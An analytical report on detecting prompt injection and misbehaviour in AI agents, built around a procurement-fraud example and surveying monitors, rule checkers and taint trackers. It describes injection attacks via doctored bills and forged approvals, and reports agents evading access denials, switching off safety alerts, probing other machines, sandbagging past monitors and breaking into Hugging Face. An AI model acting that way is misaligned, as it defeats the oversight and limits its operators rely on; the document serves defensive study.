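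The program scored each run repeatedly as it unfolded, and reached an F1 of 0.76, with precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.66. The recall figure understates its performance because Yu and colleagues labelled every stage of an attack as adversarial, including opening turns that look the same as legitimate work, so raising no alarm on those turns counts as a miss. The program needs to raise only one alarm before the harmful step to stop an attack, and it did so in 92% of attack sessions. A classifier that read only the current turn reached an F1 of 0.26, and one that read the last three turns reached 0.71. Scoring took 4.6 milliseconds, compared with about 43 for those classifiers, which used a language model to process the text.

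The trajectory features accounted for most of the detector's performance. In a separate comparison, they reached an F1 of 0.76 on their own, against 0.81 for the full set. Yu and colleagues don't explain why the full set did better there than in the main test. They say that removing the trajectory group did the most damage. This is true of the share of attacks stopped, which fell from 94% to 76%, but F1 fell slightly further without the session group (to 0.65) than without the trajectory group (to 0.68).

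The test also favoured the program, because Yu and colleagues designed some features around the same patterns that they put into the simulated attacks. One feature, for example, counts the turns between reading a sensitive file and sending a message, which is close to a definition of split exfiltration. The results show that a fast program can recognise patterns its designers have described, but they do not show how it would perform on an attack the designers had not considered.

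The €45,000 fraud is one such attack, since the agent sends no confidential file to anyone. Its escalating sequence of reading, editing, approving and paying would increase the cumulative risk, but so would almost the same sequence for every legitimate invoice. Still, this detector would be the easiest of these to extend. The company could add a flag for a bank account that no earlier payment had used, and a running total of payments to each supplier. After the second approval, the total would be €18,000, above the €10,000 that the agent may approve for a single invoice. Honest suppliers also exceed that total, so the company would need labelled examples of fraudulent and honest runs to learn how much weight to give the running total.

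### Drawing several agents as a graph

Larger systems often divide a task among several agents. One agent's trace may look normal even though another agent passed it a false instruction. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents such a system as a graph, in which the nodes are agents and tools and the edges are the messages and tool calls between them. A path is a chain of edges. For example, one agent reads an email and sends a message to a second agent, which then sends out a reply.

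Before the system runs, the researchers draw a graph of every connection its design allows. During a run, SentinelAgent draws a second graph of the connections that the agents actually use and checks it at three levels:

- **Nodes:** does each agent keep to its role, and does each tool return the kind of result it should?
- **Edges:** does a message contain a planted instruction or change the task without authority?
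- **Paths:** does a chain of steps match a known way of attacking the system?

SentinelAgent uses language models for most of its checks on nodes and edges. When a path matches a known attack, it checks the path's nodes and edges again with a lower threshold for suspicion. If it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to a person, because legitimate work can follow the same path.

SentinelAgent needs no past traces. During set-up, a language model reads the descriptions of the agents and tools and lists normal behaviour and likely attacks, and security experts correct the list. The SentinelAgent paper discusses treating every path outside the predicted normal ones as an attack, but predicts that this would cause too many false alarms. The detector's quality therefore depends on how well the experts know the system and can foresee attacks on it.

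One of the two case studies is an email assistant made up of three agents. The first sorts incoming mail, the second summarises important messages and the third answers routine ones. In one attack, a stranger asks what the user is doing. The sorting agent marks the message as routine, and the answering agent checks the calendar and tells the stranger that the user is at dinner with his wife. An honest request for a meeting would take the same path through the agents and tools. The two cases would differ in what the answering agent requested from the calendar and disclosed, so only the checks on nodes and edges could distinguish them.

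The second case study uses Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft. A user asks it to open a text file and process its content. The file contains a program and a forged conversation in which the user appears to approve running it. The coordinating agent passes the program to another agent, which runs it and uploads a private settings file to an outside server. SentinelAgent traced the attack from the file to the upload.

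He and colleagues report that SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both systems, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates. They created the attack traces themselves, so the case studies show that the method can work, but not how often. They also warn that SentinelAgent's language models can make mistakes or be misled by planted instructions, and that maintaining the graph may require substantial resources in long runs.

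Detecting the procurement fraud would depend largely on how the company had divided the work. Suppose one agent reads the mail, another maintains suppliers' records and a third handles invoices and payments. All three could keep to their roles, so the node checks might find nothing. The best chance of detection would be the mail agent's message telling the invoice agent to enter one bill as five, because the instruction came from a supplier instead of the clerk. Experts could also list the path from an email through a change of bank details to a payment as a known risk, but every genuine change of account would match it too. With the single agent of the original example, the graph would contain only one agent and five tools. There would be no messages between agents to check, so detection would depend almost entirely on whether a language model recognised the instruction on the bill.

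## Can actions be checked against rules, the assigned task and the source of an instruction?

Most detectors described so far learn from past runs or from faults planted in training data. A company can also check a run against what it already knows, namely its own rules, the task it set and which text came from outsiders. These checks need no history of normal behaviour, so they can work on an agent's first day.

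A specification is a written, machine-checkable rule about what must, may or must not happen in a trajectory. Unlike a permission check, it can refer to earlier calls, running totals and approvals.

### Two rules for the procurement agent

Two rules would have covered the €45,000 fraud, in which the agent changed a supplier's bank account and split one bill into five invoices. Under the first, the agent may not schedule a payment to a supplier within seven days of a change to its bank details, unless someone other than the agent has approved the change:

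Whenever pay(s, t) follows change(s, u) by less than 7 days, there must be an approve(s, v) with u < v < t.

Here s is the supplier, and t, u and v are the times of the payment, the change and the separate approval. The second rule limits the invoices that the agent may approve for one supplier in one day:

For every supplier s and day d, the sum of amounts the agent approves for s on d ≤ €10,000.

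The table shows what a monitor would find if it recorded violations without stopping the agent.

| Call | What the agent does | Total approved that day | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Changes the bank account | €0 | None, but the seven days begin |
| 8 | Approves the first invoice | €9,000 | None |
| 9 | Approves the second invoice | €18,000 | Daily limit |
| 10–12 | Approves the other three | €45,000 | Daily limit |
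| 13–17 | Schedules the five payments | €45,000 | Seven-day rule |

Calls 8 and 9 look the same on their own and can be told apart only by the running total. If the monitor blocked calls 9 to 12, the agent could still try to pay the one invoice it had approved, but the seven-day rule would block that payment.

Both rules also interrupt legitimate work. If a supplier sends five genuine bills of €9,000 in a week and the agent processes them together on Friday, they will exceed the daily limit, and the finance manager will have to approve four of them. The monitor must also keep records between runs, because the account may have been changed days earlier during a different task.

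### How VIGIL checks a rule

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks each call against rules of this kind before the call takes effect. The program is for agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools, often from outside suppliers. A skill's documentation may include rules such as "validate this file before using it", but usually nothing enforces them.

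VIGIL first converts every call so far into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or failure status and a short record of the output. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then translates the written rules into a formal language. The model may use only actions, argument names and values that occur in the run, and the program rejects any rule it can't connect to them. The formal language has six main forms, including one that bans an action and one that allows an action only after a specified earlier one.

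A solver, rather than the language model, decides whether the run broke a rule. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If the facts of the run contradict the rule, the solver returns a smallest set of conflicting conditions, which identifies the offending call. VIGIL can then block that call. If a rule requires something to happen later, VIGIL checks it at the end of the run.

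In one recorded run, an agent processed dashcam video for a self-driving system. It estimated how the camera had moved, used the estimate to mark moving objects, and checked the format of the final file. Every call succeeded, but the agent broke a rule that required it to check the estimate before using it. The formal rule gives the same label, x, to the estimate the agent uses and the one it checks, so checking a different file doesn't satisfy the rule. A company could use the same method to make sure that an approval for one bank account didn't cover another.

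The two procurement rules would need adapting because VIGIL's events have an order but no clock times, and its language can't add up amounts. The gateway could calculate the number of days since an unapproved account change and the day's running total, and attach both to each call. Each rule would then become a simple ban on certain values.

VIGIL also treats anything missing from the trace as something that did not happen. If the approvals log were out of service, VIGIL would block a payment that had been approved. Brömme would instead have the monitor report the approval as unknown.

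### How VIGIL performed

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 agent runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, two earlier systems that check each call as the agent proposes it, and with Claude Opus 4.6, which read the whole run and judged it without a solver.

| System | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 0.926 |
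| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 | 0.768 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 0.576 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 0.503 |

The selection of runs favoured a monitor that reads traces. The researchers counted a run as a violation only if they could identify both the broken rule and the responsible calls in the trace, and discarded runs with too little evidence to judge. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL's F1 was at most 0.003 higher than the next best system's. Its advantage therefore seems to be in checking rules that depend on earlier events.

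Detection depended on detailed records as well as good rules. Removing argument values from VIGIL's events reduced its recall from 95.8% to 63.9%. Some violations remained hidden even with full arguments. In one run, a script created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file, although the rules required an integrity check in between. Both steps happened inside the script, so the trace contained only the call that started it.

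Translating the rules caused some of the false alarms. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. A company can reduce this risk by having someone review each translated rule once and then reusing it. Reuse would also save time, because translation took an average of 4.05 of the 4.38 seconds VIGIL needed per run.

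The researchers then ran VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, replacing outside commands with harmless stand-ins. They confirmed 34 of its 44 alerts as violations. One Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a command-line program was missing or older than a certain version. The agent's version check did not return the required result, but the agent continued with the deployment. These runs show that agents break written rules even without an attacker, but the study does not report how many violations VIGIL missed in them.

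### Privacy rules that depend on earlier events

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies the same idea to data protection law. Its program, C-Trace, checks agents against four GDPR principles. An agent needs consent before it uses personal data for certain purposes, may use data only for declared purposes, may handle only the data each purpose needs, and may not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for it to be deleted.

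The consent rule has nearly the same form as the seven-day rule. If event i uses personal data for a purpose that requires consent, an earlier event j < i must record consent for that purpose. In one example, a customer of an online shop writes that she agreed to marketing yesterday and asks the agent to sign her up. The agent tries to send a marketing email, and C-Trace blocks it. Her message does not count as consent, because only the shop's own consent system can create a consent event. The manufacturer would need the same restriction on approvals, or a fraudster could write "your finance manager has approved this" at the foot of a bill.

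The researchers tested C-Trace on four agents, for retail, air travel, healthcare and bank onboarding, with 400 attack conversations each. The agents ran on gpt-4o-mini and were told not to refuse requests. When every event had the correct data labels, C-Trace blocked every violation and raised no false alarms. This mainly confirms that the rules work as written, because the researchers judged success using the same trace and policy that C-Trace reads. The comparison with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data, is more informative. Presidio checks one message or call at a time and had no record of whether anyone had consented, so it let nearly all the consent violations through.

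In practice, a program has to work out which words are personal data, and it will make mistakes. When each label was left out 10% of the time, C-Trace missed up to 12% of violations of a given kind. When labels were left out 50% of the time, it missed up to 60% of violations. When labels were wrongly added about 10% of the time, it flagged up to 16% of harmless conversations.

The law is also open to interpretation, so a formal rule may consistently apply an incorrect reading of it. The researchers gave the text of the GDPR to a separate language model and asked it to judge a sample of 251 violations. It agreed with the test's labels in 88% of cases overall, but in only 71% of those about consent.

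### Violations that no rule covers

Written rules cover only the cases their writers thought of. A more patient fraudster could tell the procurement agent to enter one €9,000 invoice a day and start paying them on the eighth day after the account change. The agent would follow both rules, but the money would still go to the wrong account. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in an NVIDIA skill, which set no limit on retries. An agent using the skill kept resubmitting failed jobs on expensive processors, and NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

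Checks derived systematically from regulations can still leave large gaps. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) reports that test cases generated from structured descriptions of four industries and their rules covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements. These tests were designed to run before deployment, but people writing rules for a live monitor face a similar problem.

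A company can make its rules cover more schemes by writing them about outcomes instead of particular tricks. For example, a rule that the agent may never pay an account that nobody else has approved, however much time has passed, stops a fraudster who waits, as well as any other scheme that ends with a payment to an unapproved new account.

Another option is to mine rules from traces, as TraceAegis does by recording the conditions under which an agent normally takes certain steps. If someone phoned the supplier before every past change of account, a program could suggest requiring the call, and the agent's owner could decide whether it was a requirement or just a habit. Mining can find precautions that nobody wrote down, but it can also turn old mistakes into rules, and it can't find a precaution that no past run contains.

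The company could instead ban everything it has not explicitly allowed, but this can block harmless actions. All 47 of Progent's false alarms in the VIGIL test were calls that its list of permitted actions did not include.

### Following outside text through a language model

The fraudster's account number travelled from an email to a payment. Information-flow tracking can be used to find such paths without a rule for each type of fraud. A program labels content from outsiders as untrusted, keeps the label on anything derived from it, and raises an alarm if labelled content reaches a privileged action. Researchers call the entry points sources and the privileged actions sinks. For the procurement agent, the mailbox is a source, and the tools that edit bank details and schedule payments are sinks.

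In an ordinary program, the tracker can follow each copy and calculation. If the program reads an account number and stores it in a payment order, the label moves with the number. A language model receives the whole conversation and produces new text, without separate copying steps that the tracker can follow. The tracker could label everything the model writes after reading an email, but it would then flag every invoice payment.

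*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why influence through a model is harder to trace than copied data. The model may paraphrase or summarise the outside text until no phrase survives. The text may also influence a decision without appearing in the resulting call. In the procurement fraud, the account number is an exact copy, but the €9,000 figure appears nowhere on the bill. The instruction to split the bill determined the next 15 calls, though none of its words appear in them. Finally, an agent may save outside content in memory and use it in a later session, when the trace no longer includes the original email.

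Their program, NeuroTaint, builds a graph that links each source to the calls that came after it. When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint saves the label with it and restores the label when the agent next reads the note. For each sink, it then applies up to four text tests:

1. It looks for a unique code that it earlier attached to the source text.
2. It finds the longest sequence of characters that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more normally counts as a match.
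3. It compares the meanings of the two texts with embeddings, and normally requires a similarity of at least 0.60.
4. It splits a long source into pieces and compares each piece separately, so that one planted sentence doesn't get lost in a long page.

If none of these finds a link, NeuroTaint tests whether the outside text influenced the agent's decision. It replaces the text with a neutral phrase such as "No relevant information found" and, without running the agent again, uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the call. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports that the text influenced the decision.

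### What NeuroTaint found

Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark that labelled such flows, so they built one with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, outside content was meant to reach or influence a sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200 scenarios, for an F1 of 0.928. FIDES, an earlier system that mostly looks for a path from a source tool to a sink tool, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.522.

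NeuroTaint had the most trouble with paraphrased text. It found every flow that left an exact or partial copy, but missed 10 of the 85 that it could recognise only by meaning. It also missed 3 of the 40 in which the source text influenced only a decision. Most false alarms came from scenarios where the agent wrote about the same topic as the source or used facts that the model could produce without it.

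The agents in the main test ran on gpt-4.1-mini. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model often stopped before reaching the sink. The test still counted those scenarios as positive, so the lower recall reflects both flows that NeuroTaint missed and attacks that never reached the sink.

The more serious limitation is that an untrusted flow may be part of the job. A genuine supplier also announces its new bank account by email, and NeuroTaint would find the same path from the mailbox to the supplier's record. Its 8% false-positive rate was measured on scenarios without a flow, so it doesn't show how often NeuroTaint would flag legitimate work. Cai and colleagues propose asking the user to confirm whether each flow is harmful. They also tried a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, as reviewer, and it dismissed all 16 false alarms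 but also 8 of the 187 real flows.

The manufacturer could reduce the number of flows to review by setting rules for individual fields. The invoice number and amount have to come from the bill, but a new account number could require confirmation from another source. Agent-Sentry collects the information needed for such a rule because it records the earlier result that supplied each argument.

NeuroTaint works on completed runs, so it can't block a call. It adds an average of only a quarter of a second to each unit of work it audits, so its results would arrive in time to cancel a payment scheduled for the next morning, but not to stop an email the agent had already sent.

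### Repeating a step with weaker instructions

An agent's operator can also test what caused a call before allowing it. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, propose measuring how much more likely a call becomes because of the directive force of outside content:

control effect = log p(call) − log p₀(call)

The control effect is log(p/p₀), where p is the probability of the call when the agent reads the original content, and p₀ is the probability when the content still supplies facts but no longer directs the agent. If p is 80% and p₀ is 4%, the effect is log(0.80/0.04), or about 3.0 using natural logarithms. If p₀ is also 80%, the effect is zero.

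Model providers often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses an approximation. Whenever the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard reruns the model with the same request and earlier actions but rewritten tool results. It turns structured data into plain sentences and instructions into statements about what the text says. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." A stronger setting also weakens stated reasons, so a payment described as required becomes one that the text claims is relevant.

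AttriGuard then compares the calls and blocks the original if the second run doesn't use the same tool. If both the tool and the arguments match, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, another language model decides whether the call is still consistent with the user's task. The agent still works from the original text, because rewriting can remove details it needs. In a test where the agent worked only from rewritten text, it completed 61.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.6% under the normal design.

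He et al. tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, messaging, travel and banking work. Without a defence, four standard types of prompt injection succeeded in an average of 16.9% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% with Llama 3.3 70B. With AttriGuard, none succeeded. Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked and could try repeatedly succeeded in fewer than one in ten of 61 sampled cases with each model. That is a small sample, but the other defences in the same test did much worse.

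AttriGuard's main drawback was that it slowed the agents down. An average task took about 32 seconds instead of 11 with Gemini, and 41 instead of 14 with Llama. Out of 92 harmless tasks, Gemini completed nine more with AttriGuard than without it, while Llama completed five fewer. Llama had particular trouble with long travel bookings, because it often chose different steps in the second run even when nobody had planted an instruction. CaMeL, a stricter defence in which the agent plans its actions before it reads outside content, also stopped every standard attack, but Gemini completed only 38% of harmless tasks with it.

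### Vague tasks and delegated decisions

AttriGuard's test assumes that the user's request determines most of what the agent should do. But users sometimes deliberately let outside content decide, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list in a shared file. Anyone who can edit the file can then add a task. The AttriGuard paper treats cases where the user fully delegates the decision as out of scope. It excludes these cases and attacks that affect only the agent's written answers, which together account for 4 of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks and 62 of its 944 attack cases.

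Many office tasks leave some decisions to the documents the agent reads, though few leave all of them. "Process the week's invoices" lets the suppliers' bills determine whom the agent pays and how much. If AttriGuard rewrote the doctored bill, the agent might read in the second run that "the text states that the supplier has a new account". This looks like an ordinary fact, so the agent might update the account again, and AttriGuard would let the change through. The request to split the bill is more clearly an instruction. Once AttriGuard had weakened it, the agent might enter one invoice for €45,000. The other language model would then have to decide whether five invoices of €9,000 were still consistent with the task, with little help from the clerk's four-word request.

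A more precise task would help with both calls. The shop's policy in C-Trace assigns each tool to a declared purpose. In the same way, the manufacturer could decide that processing invoices includes entering, approving and paying them but not changing bank details. A bill with a new account number would have to wait until someone started a separate task. That would delay payments to genuine suppliers who had changed banks, but the company would no longer need a program to infer what the clerk meant.

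When the company can't settle the question in advance, the agent can ask for approval. VIGIL supports this by returning the offending call and letting the company choose whether to stop the run, ask the user or return to an earlier state. Approval is practical only if such cases are rare. In the procurement agent's log, only one supplier look-up in a hundred led directly to a change of bank details, so sending each change to an employee would seldom interrupt the work. The employee should confirm the change by calling a number already in the company's records, since the number on the bill may belong to the fraudster.

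## Can another language model judge the whole trajectory?

A monitor model reads an agent's whole trajectory and judges whether it is acceptable, whereas AttriGuard uses a second language model on individual calls. The monitor needs no history of normal runs and no separate rule for each type of fraud, because it can use what it learned in training about invoices, approvals and fraud. But in the VIGIL test, Claude Opus 4.6 missed a third of the rule violations even though it read complete runs.

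### What the monitor reads and what it answers

A program builds the monitor's input from the trace, normally including the task, the agent's standing instructions, and each tool call with its result. Some monitors also receive the agent's chain of thought, the working text that a reasoning model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that such models often wrote their plans openly in it, including the words "Let's hack", and that a second language model could flag these cases.

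The monitor also gets instructions about what to look for. For the procurement agent, the company could ask whether any action went beyond the clerk's task, got round a limit or followed an instruction from somebody other than the clerk. The answer could have a fixed form, with a category, a severity grade and the numbers of the calls that support the finding. For the €45,000 fraud, a good answer would be "approval limit avoided, high severity, calls 3–12", with a second entry for the bank account changed in call 2. The monitor could detect the avoided limit by comparing the bill with the five invoices, even if its instructions didn't mention split bills.

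The severity grade determines who looks at a case and how soon. OpenAI reserves its highest grade for rare conduct such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently pursues a hidden aim, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). An accounts department would need a different scale, perhaps with the top grade for payments to unconfirmed accounts.

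### Keeping up with a long run

The procurement run has only 17 calls, but an agent that works for days can produce more text than a model can read at once. Repeated checks also use a lot of compute. A monitor that rereads the whole run after each of 1,000 calls reads 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 calls in total. Checking after every 50 calls reduces this to 10,500, but the agent can make up to 49 more calls after a harmful one before the next check.

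OpenAI checks most agent activity with little computation and examines a small part of it thoroughly. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system, which the company published in October 2026. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check the numbers inside the agent's model for worrying patterns while it writes. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs events from the available transcripts and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. Diario TI's *OpenAI* adds that, for sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert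 a person.

Some traffic, including all internal use of the coding agent Codex, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks these runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

Summaries often drop the user's restrictions, so it is sensible to run a check at the moment of summarising. But according to Diario TI, the reviewer works with the same context the agent had when it acted. If a summary has dropped the clerk's instruction not to change bank details, the reviewer may not have it either. The investigating agent can read the full history, but it starts only after the reviewer flags something.

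All this takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored agents. A company that rents its model over the internet usually can't add activation probes, because it has no access to the model's internal numbers. It could instead apply a filter that needs less computing power to the trace, such as the fraud-style risk score of Yu and colleagues, and send only high-scoring runs to a monitor model. Any misdirected run that scored low would then never reach the monitor.

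### Five months of monitoring at OpenAI

The largest published trial of a monitor model covers OpenAI's own coding agents. These agents are a demanding case because they can reach some company systems and inspect the code and documentation of their safeguards. In the version OpenAI described in March 2026, a monitor built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviewed each session within 30 minutes after it ended, including the messages, chain of thought, tool calls and results. The monitor graded what it found and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers.

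IT Brief UK reports that the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories. The system missed less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly in custom-built or local set-ups. Coverage by volume is excellent, but agents in unusual set-ups may also have unusual permissions.

No real conversation triggered the highest severity grade. About 1,000 triggered a moderate one, and many of these came from OpenAI staff testing the system. If one conversation is roughly one trajectory, there was at most one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories. The rate of misbehaviour could be lower than this, because staff tests and false alarms inflate the count, or higher, because missed cases reduce it.

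In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways round it. It divided its work into small steps so that no single one looked suspicious, then gave up and switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of OpenAI's instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour. New wording made similar incidents less frequent, but some still occurred. A filter that only blocked the forbidden steps would have left the faulty instructions in place.

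### Why agreement with employees does not measure recall

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through other channels, as well as incidents that nobody had reported. Employees report only the bad trajectories they notice, so this does not show that the monitor's recall is 100%.

Suppose agents produced 500 bad trajectories. Employees reported 20 of them, and the monitor flagged those 20 and another 130. Measured against the employees' reports, the monitor's recall would be 100%, but its actual recall would be 150/500, or 30%, because neither the monitor nor the employees caught the other 350.

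Employees tend to notice conspicuous failures, such as a deleted folder, so the 20 reports are not a random sample of all bad trajectories. A monitor is likely to detect conspicuous failures easily too, and both can miss quieter ones. Flagging all 20 is therefore weaker evidence of high recall than it would be with a random sample, where a monitor with a recall of 86% would flag all 20 only about one time in twenty.

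A better test is to plant known failures among ordinary runs and count how many the monitor finds. OpenAI did this with an agent instructed to sabotage changes to code, and its latest monitor caught every case. The company acknowledged that the test was easier than real use in several respects, and that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in everyday traffic.

Its newer system also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. If this sample contained three genuine problems, the probes would have missed about 60 in all (3/0.05). The sample would not reveal problems that the reviewer model also fails to recognise. To find those, people would have to read some of the runs that every layer had cleared.

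### A monitor that reads the run as it unfolds

A monitor that reads a session only after it ends can't prevent a payment made during it. After a long-running internal model misbehaved in 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitor that follows the trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting round a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

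OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of recreated situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It did not publish the number of cases, the detection rate or the false alarm rate.

OpenAI described three of the misses. In one, the model started a second coding session with a risky setting that it didn't need. In another, it explored its user's other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some of other employees' machines. In the third, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The harm in the last two cases was small partly because the attempts failed. A company whose agent shared a server with its payroll system might grade the third case as serious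 whatever the outcome.

The replay has other weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same misconduct the second time, because its choices vary and the reconstructions were imperfect. OpenAI had also used earlier incidents to improve the model and its safeguards, so the test mainly covered failures the company already knew about. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but that finding also depends on what its monitors and staff could notice.

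### When the monitor resembles the agent

OpenAI uses its own models to monitor its own models, which raises two concerns. The first is that similar models may make the same mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 20% of bad runs would together miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same runs.

The other concern is collusion. A model disposed to hide its own conduct might also, when serving as the monitor, deliberately fail to report a copy of itself. In a public discussion of the March results, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitoring agreed that this risk should be measured. The researcher said that several monitors, including older models, read each trajectory, and that it made sense for now to use the most powerful models as the main monitors because the usual problem was that models tried too hard to complete the task.

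The reply is reasonable for the failures seen so far, because a strong model is more likely to understand a complicated workaround. But OpenAI's finding that its agents showed no motives beyond their tasks comes largely from the same monitors, and colluding monitors would have produced the same finding. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents later weakened and switched off alerts in an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks, and that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

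A company that buys its agents can reduce both risks more easily than OpenAI can by choosing a monitor from another provider. Models from different providers may still share weaknesses because they are trained on much of the same public text. The company should also keep the monitor's settings and alerts where the agent has no permission to change them.

### Planted text in the monitor's input

A monitor has to read the doctored bill to recognise the procurement fraud, so the fraudster can write to the monitor as well as to the agent. The fraudster could add a line to the bill saying that the finance manager had already agreed to the five instalments. Like the agent, the monitor is vulnerable to prompt injection, so it may treat the claim as true.

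OpenAI's main published answer is to train models to resist planted instructions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the flagship model it released in September 2026, reports that resistance to instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt. About two attempts in a thousand still succeed. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, a fraudster who sent 100 doctored bills would have a 19% chance of at least one success. The test measured attacks on the model as an agent, and misleading it as a monitor could be easier or harder.

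Leaving tool results out of the monitor's input would remove most of the planted text, but also the evidence that the account number came from the bill. The company could run one monitor with the results and another without them, and have a person review any run on which they disagree. It could also keep the daily approval limit as a fixed rule that checks the running total, because a total of €45,000 would exceed the €10,000 limit regardless of any text on the bill.

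### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

Chain of thought is useful to a monitor because it can reveal an intention before the agent acts, but training can easily make it less reliable. In 2025 research, OpenAI found that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" during training did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade the chain of thought when it trains its models. It later disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought of several models. It found no clear reduction in what monitors could detect, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

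The Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested this both without interfering and while giving the model reasons to evade the monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating details. When OpenAI pushed it to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

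OpenAI replies that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The company still takes the trend seriously and wants ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought.

The two changes are hard to separate. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Either better conduct or a less revealing chain of thought would produce that result. Other tests that examine only the model's actions support OpenAI's reading more directly, because an agent can't complete a forbidden payment without making the tool call.

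Some outside experts worry more about the next models than about Astra, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). They are concerned about looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times and can do more of their work without writing anything down. They fear that other companies will take the technique further until people can't read the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

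For the procurement agent, a monitor needs the tool results more than the chain of thought. Without the chain of thought, the trace would still contain the bill, the new account number and the five payments. It would be harder to tell whether the agent split the bill to avoid the limit or because it thought the instruction reflected the supplier's normal practice, but the accountant would need to stop the payments either way. The chain of thought matters more when the actions look the same and only their purpose differs, as with the scheduling assistant that chose its free slots according to confidential appointments.

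OpenAI now also monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company. This doesn't replace a customer's own monitor, because OpenAI's is meant to detect a misbehaving model and could take the €10,000 limit into account only if the limit appeared in the text the agent was working on.

### How long misbehaviour went unnoticed in 2026

A monitor can't detect anything in runs it doesn't read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an internal security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a cybersecurity tool had raised an alert on 27 June about activity in the same series of tests, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A second alert followed on 5 July. OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

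The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Another security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

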